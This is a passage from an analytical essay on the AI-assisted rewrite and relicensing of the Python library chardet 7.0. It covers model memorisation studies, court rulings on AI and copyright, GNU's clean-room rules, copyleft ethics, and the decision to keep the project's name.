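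The behavioural matches weaken Blanchard's case less than they seem to, because copyright lets anyone reproduce what a function does. They matter more when a function contains arbitrary choices. In one example, the original function had fixed values for particular cities, and the model reproduced most of its behaviour in completely restructured code. Chardet's closest equivalents are its table of encoding names and its cut-off values. A low similarity score would not rule out that the model had reproduced these from memory.

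Repetition in the training data increases the risk that a model will reproduce code. The Python functions that the largest model reproduced only in behaviour had an average of 83 close variants in the training data, compared with 14 for functions it didn't reproduce. Other projects have bundled chardet and ported it to other languages, so Claude's training data probably included its design many times. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025), a study of a training method meant to limit memorisation, found that models memorise licence texts far more often than any other type of snippet. Models also memorised documentation, data structures and unique code, though mostly in approximate form.

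A benchmark from Meta comes closer to Blanchard's working method. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, gave 13 models a specification and an empty workspace and had them rebuild 186 public projects without internet access. To look for memorisation, they cut each generated program into overlapping runs of 12 tokens and calculated what share of those runs also appeared in the original:

containment = (runs of 12 tokens found in both programs) / (all runs of 12 tokens in the new program)

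A program of 1,011 tokens has 1,000 runs of 12 tokens, so if 330 of them are also in the original, the containment is 33%. Some overlap is routine, as every model reached at least 11% on at least one project. But the measure can miss copying, because changing a single token can stop up to 12 runs from matching.

| Model | Highest containment on any project | Projects above 50% | Projects above 75% |
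|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 24 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 98% | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 0 | 0 |

The results for Opus 4.6 are mildly reassuring about chardet 7.0. At most about a third of any program it wrote matched the original, even without an instruction like Blanchard's to avoid the original code. Still, 33% is too high to dismiss as routine without looking at the matching code. The results for the later Claude models are much worse. A maintainer who repeated the rewrite with one of them, from an empty folder and with no internet access, could get a program that is mostly the old code.

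If Claude had reproduced long stretches of chardet from memory, JPlag would probably have found them, but its similarity scores were very low, including a maximum of 0.65% against version 1.0. Blanchard's published comparisons cover only versions of chardet. Because training exposure extends to every public encoding detector, somebody should use the same similarity tools to compare version 7.0 with other detectors.

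### Rulings on whether a model contains copies

Courts have begun to decide whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which manages rights for composers and lyricists in Germany. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025), the court held that memorising song lyrics in a model and delivering them to a user are both acts of reproduction. German law's exception for text and data mining covered preparing training data but not memorisation.

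The judges did not think they needed to know how the model stored the lyrics. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) quotes their finding that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models", and adds that extracting them took no deceptive prompting. OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

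The Munich court ruled the same way on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, which runs an AI music generator. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that GEMA entered simple prompts naming a song's title, lyrics and style, repeated each 4 to 176 times, and documented the closest results. The court found that the model had memorised the songs. It compared this to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some of the original, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). That judgment was also open to appeal.

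An English judge reached a different result in Getty Images v. Stability AI, a week before the OpenAI ruling. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was itself an "infringing copy" of its photographs. Mondaq explains that the claim failed because the model does not store or reproduce them. The Freelance says that the Suno ruling directly contradicts this, but the two courts considered different facts. Burges Salmon points out that Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored copies, and instead argued that a model could be an infringing copy without storing one.

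Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 10 November 2026. Tobitt (2025) reports that the judge who granted permission saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software more generally. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* says Getty is asking the court to hold Stability AI liable for infringement in the UK. In the United States, the judge in Kadrey v. Meta, a case about books, did not analyse whether a model's parameters are copies. Taylor Wessing notes that memorisation came up in that case only as a risk that the model would repeat the books and harm their market.

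All of these cases concerned the company that made or offered the model, and none was about software. If the Munich view prevails and Claude can reproduce chardet on request, Anthropic may have to show that the LGPL, which allows copying under certain conditions, covers what it did. Blanchard's position depends on the program he released. A model could contain a perfect copy of chardet and still write a detector that takes nothing from it, just as a programmer with the old source saved on a laptop could.

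The rulings on outputs are closer to his situation. The Munich court held Suno responsible for songs that listeners could recognise in its model's output. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. A rewriter who publishes recognisable pieces of memorised code could expect no more leniency.

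### GNU's rule applied to chardet 7.0

GNU's rule on proprietary source code covers both consulting a program and remembering it, so it helps show how far Blanchard's methods departed from the precedent. GNU's *Referring to Proprietary Programs* first forbids contributors to consult UNIX source code "for or during" their work. The chardet rewrite broke that ban when Claude read `universaldetector.py` to write the compatibility code. The ban applies even though Blanchard hadn't asked Claude to read the file and the engine was already finished.

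The three files that Blanchard chose himself are less of a problem. GNU's rule makes no exception for them, but it was meant to keep other people's code out of GNU, and Blanchard had written nearly all of the code in these files. Claude also never opened the old probers, state machines or frequency tables during the rewrite, so it followed the rule for the code that does most of the detection.

The next words extend the ban to "any other proprietary programs", so it doesn't cover chardet, which was free software. The LGPL allows anyone to read and study the code, and GNU's own programmers reused free programs whenever they could. So Claude didn't breach the licence or, strictly, GNU's rule by reading the old files. Releasing protected code from those files under the MIT licence would breach the LGPL, however Claude had obtained it. The ban is therefore useful for judging how careful Blanchard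 was, and he was less careful than GNU on 27 February.

Under the rule, people with "a vague recollection" of a program's internals may still write an imitation. Blanchard's recollection was not vague, and the recall test shows that Claude's wasn't either, at least for the state machines. GNU wrote nothing about people who remember a program in detail. The rule can hardly be read as giving them permission, but its proposed remedy works for them too.

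That remedy is to organise the new program differently, so that the remembered details no longer apply. Version 7.0 follows this advice closely. chardet's changelog describes the internal architecture as "completely different", with only the public interface preserved. The new program has neither the two-table state machines that Claude remembered most accurately nor the UTF-8 confidence formula that it misremembered.

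Version 7.0 even matches GNU's examples, such as reading the whole input at once. The old probers updated their scores chunk by chunk, whereas version 7.0 keeps no running scores and ignores the old setting for chunk size. Blanchard wanted speed and didn't need GNU's advice to achieve it, but the change gave him the same protection.

The compatibility code is the exception. It had to keep many of the old options' names and defaults so that they would behave as before, and Claude wrote it with the old implementation in view. The advice to design differently offers the least protection for this code, which is where the ban on reading the original would have helped most.

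### Blending and taint

The results of Meeus and colleagues suggest that Perens's picture of AI as a blender is accurate for most code, since their models failed to reproduce the great majority of functions even when prompted with the original's opening. Training exposure would be harmless if the picture were always accurate. But it was badly wrong in one project tested by Ding and colleagues, where 98% of the 12-token runs in the program that Claude Fable 5 wrote also appeared in the original. Perens's advice not to reject AI-written programs applied to those with verified low similarity to other works, and checking for similarity protects a rewriter more than the blending does.

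Pilgrim's view goes too far in the other direction. He was writing about the maintainers, but if exposure alone made a rewrite derivative, the same would apply to code written by Claude. Someone who had never heard of chardet and asked Claude for an encoding detector would then have to follow the terms of chardet's LGPL. They would also have to follow the licences of every other detector in the training data, which may conflict. GNU tools written by programmers who remembered UNIX would be derivative too, as would Linux, because Torvalds knew Minix well.

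Pilgrim is right that exposure should make people suspicious. The rewriter can no longer claim that a similarity is pure coincidence, and has a reason to look for similarities before someone else does. Blanchard accepts part of this. He calls Claude's training on chardet "a real difference" from earlier reimplementations, and says the remaining question is whether it produced a derivative work. He doesn't claim that his instruction to avoid LGPL code removed the risk. A programmer who hasn't read the code can follow such an instruction, but Claude had already been trained on chardet and couldn't unlearn it on request.

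The chardet and GNU rewrites differ in how well the rewriters knew the original code. Blanchard and Claude both knew it better than someone with a vague recollection would, and a model can sometimes recite far more text than a person can. But both rewrites carry the danger that remembered expression will end up in the new program, and designing the program differently is a precaution in both cases. Rewriters who use the newer Claude models need to check the result much more thoroughly than GNU had to.

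GNU allowed people to write from memory but not with the source in front of them, so context exposure is a difference in kind. In chardet 7.0, it affects the compatibility code and some data that Blanchard mostly wrote himself, but not the code of the detection engine, which Claude had finished before it read `universaldetector.py`. In Sanfilippo's second way of rewriting a program, the agent works directly from the original source, so the exposure would affect the whole program. GNU offers no precedent for that method, even if the result copies nothing.

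## The change of licence: towards copyleft or away from it

Suppose that chardet 7.0 copies nothing that copyright protects. Hong Minhee would still object to it, and would still think that GNU is the wrong precedent to cite in its defence. Hong's objection is about the direction in which the licence moved. As an argument, it runs:

1. GNU's rewriting of UNIX deserved praise because it gave users freedoms they had lacked.
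2. chardet's rewrite took away a guarantee that users had.
3. A precedent supports a later act only if the later act shares whatever made the earlier one praiseworthy.

Therefore GNU does not support the chardet rewrite, and counts against it.

Hong's argument needs premise 3, which he doesn't state. Even with it, the premises establish only the first half of the conclusion. A person deserves praise for giving money to a hospital, but that doesn't make it robbery to keep the money. For GNU to count against Blanchard, premise 2 has to describe something wrong in itself.

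Premise 1 matches Stallman's own explanation of why GNU was right. Hong adds that this is why people cheered, but that is as much a guess about them as Sanfilippo's claim is. Some may have wanted only a good compiler that cost nothing.

Sanfilippo has good reason to hold that rules must apply whatever ends they serve. If the freedom to rewrite had depended on the rewriter's purpose, GNU would have had to persuade a judge, against AT&T's lawyers, that giving away an operating system was a worthy purpose. But Hong criticises the chardet rewrite without asking for a different legal rule. He compares the rewrite to lawful tax avoidance and to a company that legally acquires the patent on an old drug and raises its price a hundredfold. Sanfilippo also judges lawful acts when he asks good citizens to add something new to whatever they rewrite.

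### What chardet's users lost

The usual reply to premise 2 is that MIT code is still free software.

Hong quotes Zoë Kooyman, executive director of the Free Software Foundation, who said that "refusing to grant others the rights you yourself received as a user" is highly antisocial, whatever the method. Her criticism applies to Blanchard less well than Hong thinks, because Blanchard lets everyone do with version 7 what the LGPL let him do with the old one, and more. It better describes a company that improves version 7 and keeps the improvement closed, which the new licence allows. Kooyman could answer that the LGPL also entitled users to the source of any modified version that reached them, however many companies had passed it on. Blanchard did drop that guarantee, which is the one in premise 2.

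The change mostly hurts other companies' customers, such as those of the closed email archive. With version 7, they can no longer demand the source of a detector the company has improved, or a way to run the archive with a detector they have changed themselves. They lose the second right even if the company modified nothing. Few would ever have used these rights, and most have probably never heard of chardet, so the loss is small for nearly all of them.

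Hong makes the change of licence look larger by misstating the GPL. He writes that it requires people to share their source if they distribute modified code "or offer it as a networked service". The GPL has no such condition for networked services, and neither does the LGPL. The GNU Project's *How to Choose a License for Your Own Work* explains that the condition belongs to a separate licence, the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), which is otherwise almost identical to the GPL. This matters for chardet because so much software now runs on servers. A company that improved the old chardet and used it only on its own machines, to read files that customers uploaded, didn't have to share its source with those customers, so they lost nothing when the licence changed.

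Defenders of the rewrite can also say that the old versions remain available under the LGPL, and millions of people still download them. This defence weakens as those versions age, because a library that nobody maintains gradually stops being useful.

A better reply is that permissive code can go back under copyleft. Anyone may improve version 7 and release the result under the LGPL. The GNU Project recommends this for any permissively licensed program if the new version is considerably more useful than the original. UNIX users in 1983 could not do this with AT&T's code. However, a company could ignore the copyleft version and build on Blanchard's instead. And if nobody owns the copyright in the parts that Claude wrote, the LGPL would be enforceable only for what humans had added.

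### What the contributors expected

Hong makes a stronger complaint on behalf of the contributors. He describes the LGPL as a social compact among everyone who worked on chardet over twelve years that anyone who built on the library would share the result on the same terms. He argues that this compact made it rational to give work away. A court could find version 7.0 independent of the contributors' code without deciding whether Blanchard had betrayed their trust.

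GNU had no such relationship with AT&T, which had entrusted nothing to Stallman. This difference separates the two cases more sharply than the direction of the licence change does, and it would exist whichever way the licence had changed.

It is harder to say how much the compact guaranteed. The LGPL sets terms for contributed code. It doesn't commit a maintainer to using the same licence for later code, whether he writes it or has it written for him. If none of the contributors' code survives in version 7, nobody is using it on terms they didn't accept. Some contributors presumably wanted a bug fixed and never thought about the licence, and nobody seems to have asked them. Blanchard contributed more than most and had wanted a different licence for years.

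But in 2021 he complained that he had no way to relicense the library, which gave contributors some reason to rely on the LGPL, even though those who sent patches after that could have known that he wanted to change the licence.

Contributors gave the project bug reports as well as code. Blanchard required the new version to do well on chardet's test files, and Claude consulted some of the bug reports, so someone who once reported a file that chardet misread may have helped to improve version 7.0. Copyright gives that person no claim, but if they had helped because they believed in copyleft, they could fairly say that somebody should have consulted them first. Pilgrim wrote that the new licence had been brought to his attention, which suggests that Blanchard hadn't contacted him, though Pilgrim had deleted his online accounts in 2011 and must have been hard to reach.

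Such an expectation can matter even if no licence enforces it. Weinberg (2026) suggests that open-source software could learn from open hardware, whose designers have long shared their work without comprehensive copyright protection. They rely more on what people in the field think they owe one another. Hong's compact is easier to defend as a norm of this kind than as a term of the LGPL.

He also considers the position of the two writers he criticises. Sanfilippo created Redis, and Armin Ronacher created Flask, a popular framework for building websites in Python. Easier rewriting mostly lets well-known programmers like them build more things, but it may also make the licence terms stop mattering for someone with three patches in chardet. This difference may explain why neither writer says much about the contributors, though it doesn't make them wrong.

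### Ronacher's case for permissive licences

In *AI And The Ship of Theseus*, Ronacher (2026) writes that he had wanted chardet under a non-GPL licence for many years, and asks readers to consider him "a very biased person" on the subject. He thinks that society is better off when people share, and that the GPL works against sharing by restricting what people can do with the code.

Hong answers that the GPL doesn't restrict sharing, since it only requires people to share under the same terms. He thinks the benefits of permissive licences go to whoever has the most money and engineers.

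The two writers are considering different people's freedom. The MIT licence gives more freedom to the next developer, while the LGPL gives more to whoever receives that developer's product. Neither writer has data on which licence leads to more shared code in the long run. Hong says that companies routinely put GPL code into closed products in the 1990s, until enforcement improved, but he doesn't name any of them.

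chardet's own history gives Ronacher some support, because several of the projects that had trouble with the LGPL were free software themselves. Python's standard library is one. eordano (2026), in *AI Clones and the Explosion of Libre Software*, adds that the Apache Software Foundation had flagged the licence too, and that many organisations have blanket policies against every licence in the GPL family. The move to MIT therefore made chardet available to free projects as well as to closed products. Hong counts only the second group.

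eordano goes further and calls copyleft a beautiful hack that was never the goal. Corbet makes a similar remark, with some irony, when he suggests that the death of copyleft might serve its real aim, the end of copyright. But abolishing copyright wouldn't make a company publish its source code. It could still ship a program that only machines can easily read, and lock the device that runs it. Copyleft obliges people to hand over source, and nothing in eordano's picture would replace that obligation except an AI good enough to write the program again.

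Hong accuses both Sanfilippo and Ronacher of presenting a legal conclusion as a moral one. The charge doesn't really fit Ronacher, who says there is an obvious moral question but that it isn't necessarily what interests him. He is pleased with the outcome, but he doesn't claim to have shown that Blanchard treated anyone fairly.

### When GNU accepts a permissive licence

Even Stallman did not think moving away from copyleft was always wrong. He approved of it for Ogg Vorbis, a free audio format that competed with MP3, which patents restricted. In February 2001 the Vorbis developers changed their licence so that proprietary programs could include the code. Stallman called this wise in a statement that Morton (2005) reproduces on the Vorbis mailing list. He hoped that companies would adopt the format and help it beat formats "that would be restricted against our use".

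The GNU Project now admits that the plan failed. Makers of proprietary players generally left Vorbis out anyway, and the sacrifice "ultimately won us little". The project still recommends a permissive licence, preferably Apache 2.0, for libraries in the same position. It also recommends one for most programs under 300 lines, because including a copy of the GPL with them is more trouble than it's worth.

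For other libraries, the GNU Project suggests the LGPL if developers already have an established alternative under a proprietary or permissive licence, because they would use that alternative rather than accept the full GPL. It suggests the GPL if a library offers something developers can't easily get elsewhere. Stallman (1999), in *Why you shouldn't use the Library GPL for your next library*, called the choice a matter of strategy.

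Under GNU's advice, chardet should have stayed under the LGPL, because it doesn't promote a free format against a restricted one, is much longer than 300 lines, and has a permissively licensed alternative in charset-normalizer. Blanchard could reply that the LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library, and that GNU recommends the strongest copyleft that doesn't interfere with a program's purpose. But the GNU Project also says that adoption for its own sake accomplishes nothing special.

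So Stallman judges a move away from copyleft by its consequences. He would give up copyleft to help users escape something worse, but not to make a library more popular. Someone who shares this view can condemn the chardet change without holding that every step away from copyleft is wrong. The Vorbis case also differs from chardet's because the Vorbis developers were changing the terms of their own code.

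### Readline and libedit

Programmers were writing their own code to avoid GNU's licences long before AI could help them. Readline is the GNU library that lets people edit commands as they type and call up earlier ones. The GNU Project's *Why you shouldn't use the Lesser GPL for your next library* explains that Readline is under the full GPL to give free programs a feature that closed ones lacked, since nothing like it was generally available. At least one program became free software because its developers needed Readline. In *Use of Readline*, Stallman also rejected the idea that developers could avoid the licence by loading the library as a separate file when the program starts, because he saw no legal difference between that and building it into the program.

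The strategy worked on that one program, but it also gave people a reason to use something else. libedit, a line editor from the BSD family of UNIX systems, does much the same job as Readline under a permissive licence. Its developers added functions with the same names as Readline's so that many programs could switch with little effort. Like chardet's rewrite, theirs moved away from copyleft, and hardly anyone treats it as a scandal.

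PostgreSQL, a free database with a permissive licence, shows why free projects wanted the alternative. It could use both Readline and OpenSSL, a free encryption library. According to LWN, a news site about Linux, OpenSSL's licence carried extra restrictions that made it incompatible with the GPL. Debian applied the licence terms strictly and switched PostgreSQL's command-line tool to libedit. Although all the programs were free, users ended up with a line editor that many of them liked less. In *Debian readline/libedit breakage*, a thread on the PostgreSQL developers' mailing list, one participant accurately summed up Stallman's idea as forcing developers to use the GPL if they want the library.

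Whether libedit's programmers had read Readline's source is unclear. The record for the next case is much better.

### uutils and the GNU core utilities

GNU coreutils contains `ls`, `cp`, `sort` and about a hundred other basic commands, many of which GNU's volunteers wrote to replace AT&T's. uutils is a rewrite of the whole package in Rust, a newer programming language that rules out many memory errors. It is under the MIT licence, so it drops the copyleft terms that GNU applied to its own rewrites of the UNIX tools.

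Sylvestre Ledru, a director at Mozilla, took up uutils during the COVID lockdowns because he wanted to learn Rust. According to *Rewriting essential Linux packages in Rust* (Brockmeier, 2025), Ledru told a conference in February 2025 that the rewrite wasn't about security, since GNU's versions had almost no security problems, or about licensing. "I'm not interested in that debate," he said. He wanted tools that younger programmers would be willing to maintain. By then more than 530 people had contributed, and uutils passed about 500 of the 617 tests in GNU's own test suite, up from 139 in 2021.

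uutils has a stricter rule on the original source than GNU had. Its *Contributing to coreutils* says that the project cannot accept any change based on GNU's source code, and forbids contributors even to link to that code. The uutils review policy calls this "the one rule that cannot be bent". Contributors may read GNU's manuals, run GNU's programs and look at permissively licensed versions from Apple or OpenBSD. Under the same rule, a reviewer of Blanchard's project would have had to reject the compatibility code that Claude wrote after reading `universaldetector.py`.

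It is unclear whether every contributor has followed the rule against reading GNU's source. Contributors build GNU's version on their own machines to test their work, so they have its source at hand. Ledru also says that the project sends patches to GNU. Contributors can add missing tests without reading GNU's programs, but they would have to read the programs to fix them. The project doesn't ask contributors whether they have ever read GNU's code, so like GNU it relies on honesty and is not a clean room. It also accepts AI-assisted patches, while warning that assistants were trained on GPL code and can reproduce it verbatim. A contributor who is barred from reading the source of `ls` may therefore use a model that was almost certainly trained on it, as long as they take responsibility for the result.

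Ubuntu, one of the most widely used versions of Linux, announced in March 2025 that it planned to adopt uutils, and made it the default that October. Asked about the licence, Ubuntu said it was "a consideration" but "by no means a driver", and denied that this was a pointed move away from GNU. *Ubuntu's Rustification Has a New Milestone! Coreutils Migration is Complete* (Rudra, 2026) reports that version 26.10 replaced the last three GNU commands, `cp`, `mv` and `rm`.

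Complaints about rewrites dropping the GPL began well before chardet 7.0. In 2021 one LWN reader called the Rust coreutils "yet another GNU package being unGPL'ed". rahulsundaram (2021), in *Rewriting the GNU Coreutils in Rust*, replied that the project was an alternative written from scratch, and guessed that interest in Rust explained it better than licensing did. After Ubuntu's announcement, lmb (2025), in *Weakened license protection*, worried that MIT terms would erode the commons over time, which saddened him because he otherwise liked Rust a great deal.

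Another reader reported that some car makers had chosen uutils to avoid complying with the GPL. This is hearsay, but plausible. Someone replied on LWN that the choice makes no practical difference unless the manufacturers modify the code, but the GPL's requirements also apply to unmodified copies. GNU coreutils is under version 3, which requires sellers of consumer products to make the source available and, in most cases, to provide whatever owners need to install a changed version. A car maker who wants to stop owners from changing the car's software therefore has a reason to prefer the MIT licence.

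Avoiding GNU's code also had a technical drawback, since decades of use had given GNU's developers time to find and fix bugs. The commenter ballombe argued on LWN (2025) that if uutils had accepted the GPL, its programmers could have translated GNU's C code into Rust instead of starting from scratch, and so avoided introducing new bugs. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* gives this some support. An outside security firm audited uutils between December 2025 and March 2026 and found 113 issues of varying severity, most of which the project then fixed.

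uutils is the most useful comparison for testing Hong's argument. Its licence moved the same way as chardet's, from copyleft to MIT, and it affects far more basic software. Yet GNU coreutils continues under the GPL with its own maintainers and name, and the people who contributed to it have lost none of their project. Users who dislike the change can install GNU's version on Ubuntu. If uutils seems less objectionable than chardet 7.0, as it does to many people, the direction of the licence can't be the reason. The likelier reasons are that Blanchard was the maintainer of the project he replaced and, as the next section discusses, that he kept its name.

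### Bash and Next.js

Vercel, a web hosting company, used AI to write its own version of Bash, GNU's shell. It also maintains Next.js, a framework for building websites, under the MIT licence. In early 2026, one engineer at Cloudflare, a competitor, used AI to write a replacement for Next.js in a week. According to eordano, Vercel's chief executive called the replacement intellectually dishonest, and security researchers found dozens of vulnerabilities in it within days.

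Ronacher mentions Vercel's reaction as an irony, but Hong thinks it refutes him. Hong takes Vercel to imply that rewriting GPL software is a victory for sharing, but rewriting Vercel's software is an outrage. That may well be a fair description of Vercel, but it isn't an argument against Ronacher, who didn't complain about Cloudflare and could welcome both rewrites without contradicting himself. Sanfilippo makes the same sort of mistake when he accuses his critics of having cheered for GNU.

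Cloudflare's reimplementation of Next.js suggests that a rewrite can anger people even when no copyleft is at stake. Next.js was already under the MIT licence, so Cloudflare could have copied the code outright as long as it kept the notices, and no user lost a freedom. Vercel was still angry, because a competitor had reproduced years of its work in a week. Some of the anger about chardet may have the same source, and that part would have remained even if Blanchard had kept the LGPL.

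### Three harder cases

Suppose a company has an AI agent write a closed program that behaves exactly like GNU's `grep` but copies nothing protected. Hong must condemn this, since it moves from copyleft to proprietary. Sanfilippo's argument commits him to calling it fair, which many admirers of GNU will find hard to accept. Stallman would object to the company selling any closed search tool, and just as much if its programmers had never heard of `grep`. On his view, the wrong lies in denying users their freedom, and the rewriting adds little to it. People who don't think closed software is wrong in itself will find it hard to say why this program is wrong.

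Rewriting a proprietary tool under the MIT licence is praiseworthy by Hong's first premise, because users gain freedoms they lacked. Berkeley's programmers did roughly this when they replaced AT&T's code in their version of UNIX, and GNU's programmers were glad to hear of their plans. But users of such a rewrite have exactly the same rights as chardet 7's users, so Hong can call one change good and the other bad only by comparing each with what came before. That is a reasonable way to judge, but it counts against Blanchard less than it seems to, because the old chardet is still available on the old terms to anyone willing to maintain it.

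In the third case, chardet would move from the LGPL to the full GPL. Blanchard could have done this without rewriting anything, because version 2.1 of the LGPL lets anyone apply the GPL to a copy of the library instead. If moving towards copyleft is what counts, Hong should approve. But companies that had built closed products around chardet could no longer use new versions in them, and would say that Blanchard had taken away something they relied on. This is the same complaint as in premise 2, but Hong is less inclined to defend the people making it. He does have a good answer, which is that the contributors had agreed to a licence that allowed this change but not the move to MIT, so the compact permitted the terms to become stricter but not looser.

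That answer again relies on the contributors, as does most of what remains of Hong's objection. The move away from copyleft is a good reason not to cite GNU as proof that dropping the LGPL was fair, because the chardet case lacks what made GNU admirable. It is much weaker as proof that Blanchard acted unfairly, since libedit and uutils also offered permissive alternatives to copyleft code without obviously wronging anyone. Blanchard's contributors have a stronger complaint, but how much stronger depends on what they were counting on, which only they can say.

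None of this affects whether version 7.0 is lawful. A reader of the technology news site OSnews proposed the reverse case, in which somebody feeds the Windows source code to a language model and releases the output under the GPL as "Doors". The reader thought this would be as legitimate as the chardet rewrite. Hong's first premise would support releasing Doors, since that would turn the best-known proprietary system into free software. But if Microsoft's lawyers found enough copied code in Doors, a judge would stop its distribution, regardless of the freedom its licence gave users.

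## Replacing a project under its own name

In the 1980s, a UNIX administrator who wanted GNU's `make` had to obtain, compile and install it, and one who did nothing kept AT&T's version. GNU's programmers reused command names so that existing scripts would work, and Blanchard kept chardet's function names for the same reason. But GNU's programmers couldn't put their own `ls` into AT&T's next release. Blanchard controlled the name of the chardet package, and by keeping it he could deliver his rewrite to people who hadn't chosen it.

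### How version 7.0 reached its users

A Python program lists the packages it depends on by name, often with limits on their versions. When someone installs the program on a clean machine, Python's standard installer, pip, looks up each name on PyPI, the public package index. It discards versions that fall outside the limits or need a newer Python, then installs the newest remaining version that is compatible with the other packages.

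Suppose the company with the email archive builds its product on a clean machine on 1 March 2026 and again on 3 March. Which chardet it gets depends on how its engineers wrote one line:

| Line in the list | Version on 1 March | Version on 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| `chardet` | 6.0.0 | 7.0.0 |
| `chardet<7` | 6.0.0 | 6.0.0 |
| `chardet==5.2.0` | 5.2.0 | 5.2.0 |

With the first line, the company gets a new detector and a new licence without anyone editing a file. pip displays the version number but not the licence. An engineer could learn of the change from the changelog, which lists it among the release's highlights. Many companies also run scanners that compare each package's licence with a list of approved ones. Those lists usually include MIT and often leave out the LGPL, so the update was more likely to clear a warning than to cause one. The company's customers would not notice that they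 had lost the right to the source of an improved detector.

Some projects did have a safeguard. Requests, a very popular library for fetching web pages, checks which chardet version it finds and prints a warning if the version is too new. McGregor (2026), in *python3-requests*, explains that the limit was set where it was only because no higher version existed when requests 2.32 came out. The commit log in Chromium's copy of requests shows that another contributor, Amin Vakil, raised the limit to 7 about a week before chardet 7.0 came out. On the day of the release, Blanchard wrote a patch that raised it to 8. The maintainers accepted both changes, and Requests' *2.33.0 (2026-03-25)* (2026) was the first release to include them. The check concerned compatibility and did not consider the licence.

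### The case for "detectchar"

Corbet imagines Blanchard instead publishing a new module, "detectchar", with the same interface as chardet. He thinks it would have drawn far less disapproval. The code could be identical to version 7.0, so the thought experiment isolates the effect of the name. Willison asks whether a release under a new name would have been easier to defend.

In *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*, Kladaric makes the fullest case against keeping the name. Blanchard says version 7.0 is independent of the old chardet, yet he published it as the next version of chardet, which Kladaric considers inconsistent. He argues that the value was in the name, because thousands of projects listed chardet as a dependency and had trusted it for years. In his view, Blanchard should have declared version 6 the last LGPL release, given it security fixes only, and published the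 rewrite as a new package that people could adopt when they liked.

The charge of inconsistency is weak, because "independent" is a claim about copyright, and a carmaker can put an old model's name on a car that shares no parts with it. Kladaric's point about trust is stronger. People who let chardet update automatically could expect its maintainer to change the code, even drastically, but had less reason to expect new license terms. Blanchard also presents the two programs as one project. He has restored Pilgrim's lost early commits to the repository, and *chardet 7.7.0* (Blanchard, 2026) gives instructions for viewing everything since 2006 as a single history.

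Jonathan LaCour, a fellow of the Python Software Foundation, prefers the MIT licence and doesn't object to using AI. He writes in Mission Cloud's *Before You Use AI to Rewrite a GPL Library, Read This* that under a different name the affair would have been "a big fat nothing-burger". Blanchard agrees. They may be too optimistic, since Cloudflare gave its replacement for Next.js a new name and still angered Vercel.

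LaCour also gets the copyright question wrong. He calls version 7.0 a derivative work because Blanchard and Claude both knew the old code, but says that a new implementation under a new name would have been perfectly defensible. Changing the name from chardet to detectchar wouldn't change whether the code contains protected expression.

### Blanchard's reasons for keeping the name

Blanchard planned from the start to keep the name, and he defends the choice by pointing to chardet's 130 million monthly downloads. Under the old name, everyone gets the faster detector at their next update, which he thinks could even save a measurable amount of energy. If he had released a new package such as "chardet-next", he would have had to deprecate the old one, causing warnings on millions of installations, and some projects would never have switched. He adds that he has maintained chardet for over 12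 years and thought a transparent upgrade was better for users than a split.

He is probably right that migration is slow. The requests library stopped requiring chardet in 2021, and five years later people were still downloading chardet in enormous numbers. But a new name can spread quickly when one big project adopts it. Requests made charset-normalizer its default because some users couldn't accept a mandatory LGPL dependency, and from then on new installations came with charset-normalizer.

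Most users also gained less speed than Blanchard's comparison suggests. He says version 7 is almost 50 times as fast as version 6, but version 6 was only eight days old, and by his own figures version 5.2.0 was five times as fast as version 6. For anyone moving from 5.2.0, version 7 was therefore at most about ten times as fast. Downloads don't measure use either, since an automated test may install chardet and never call it. Blanchard also gives no estimate of the energy saved.

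Users could have switched to a new package without rewriting their code, because a package's name on PyPI can differ from the name programs use to import it. When the image library Pillow replaced the neglected PIL, projects changed a line in their dependency lists and their code could keep importing `PIL`. The drawback is that two packages supplying the same module overwrite each other's files if somebody installs both.

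Blanchard's reasons support keeping the name, but they don't explain why he had to change the licence at the same time. If the rewrite was his to license, he could have published it as chardet under the LGPL and offered the same code as detectchar under MIT. Existing users would have got the speedup immediately, and anyone who wanted looser terms could have used detectchar. The LGPL copy would have protected little, since a company could take the MIT one, but nobody's terms would have changed unless they chose to switch.

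### Who may decide

After Pilgrim deleted his accounts in 2011, David Cramer, Erik Rose, Toshio Kuratomi, Ian Cordasco and Blanchard continued the project. Kladaric counts nearly 700 commits by Blanchard and 48 by the next most active contributor, and says the other two members of the team had made no commits since 2017 or earlier. In practice, whoever controls a package's listing on PyPI decides what people get when they install it.

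Kladaric writes that nothing governs a project's name. PyPI does have a policy, PEP 541, for transferring an abandoned name to a new maintainer. The applicant must have tried to reach the owner and must explain why a fork under a different name wouldn't be enough. But the policy is for people who want a name they don't control, and Blanchard already controlled the name "chardet".

GNU's compiler, GCC, was also replaced under its own name. In 1997, programmers frustrated by its slow development started a separate version called EGCS. It did so well that in 1999 the Free Software Foundation made the EGCS team GCC's official maintainers, and their compiler took over the GCC name. The team had first competed under another name, had the foundation's consent to the replacement, and kept the GPL.

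Chardet had nobody in the Foundation's position. Pilgrim had been away for nearly 15 years, and if absent authors had a permanent veto, many old libraries could never change. The other natural authority, the person doing the work, was the one who wanted the change. He could still have asked users and contributors what they thought, but he released the rewrite only five days after starting it, which left them little time to answer.

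### What trademark law adds

Trademark law usually governs disputes over a product's name. It protects the name as a sign of who stands behind the product, and the product itself can change completely. Meeker suggests that Blanchard may effectively control the name, since he did as much as anybody to make chardet what it is now. She accepts that reusing the name could cause confusion and may have been a strategic mistake.

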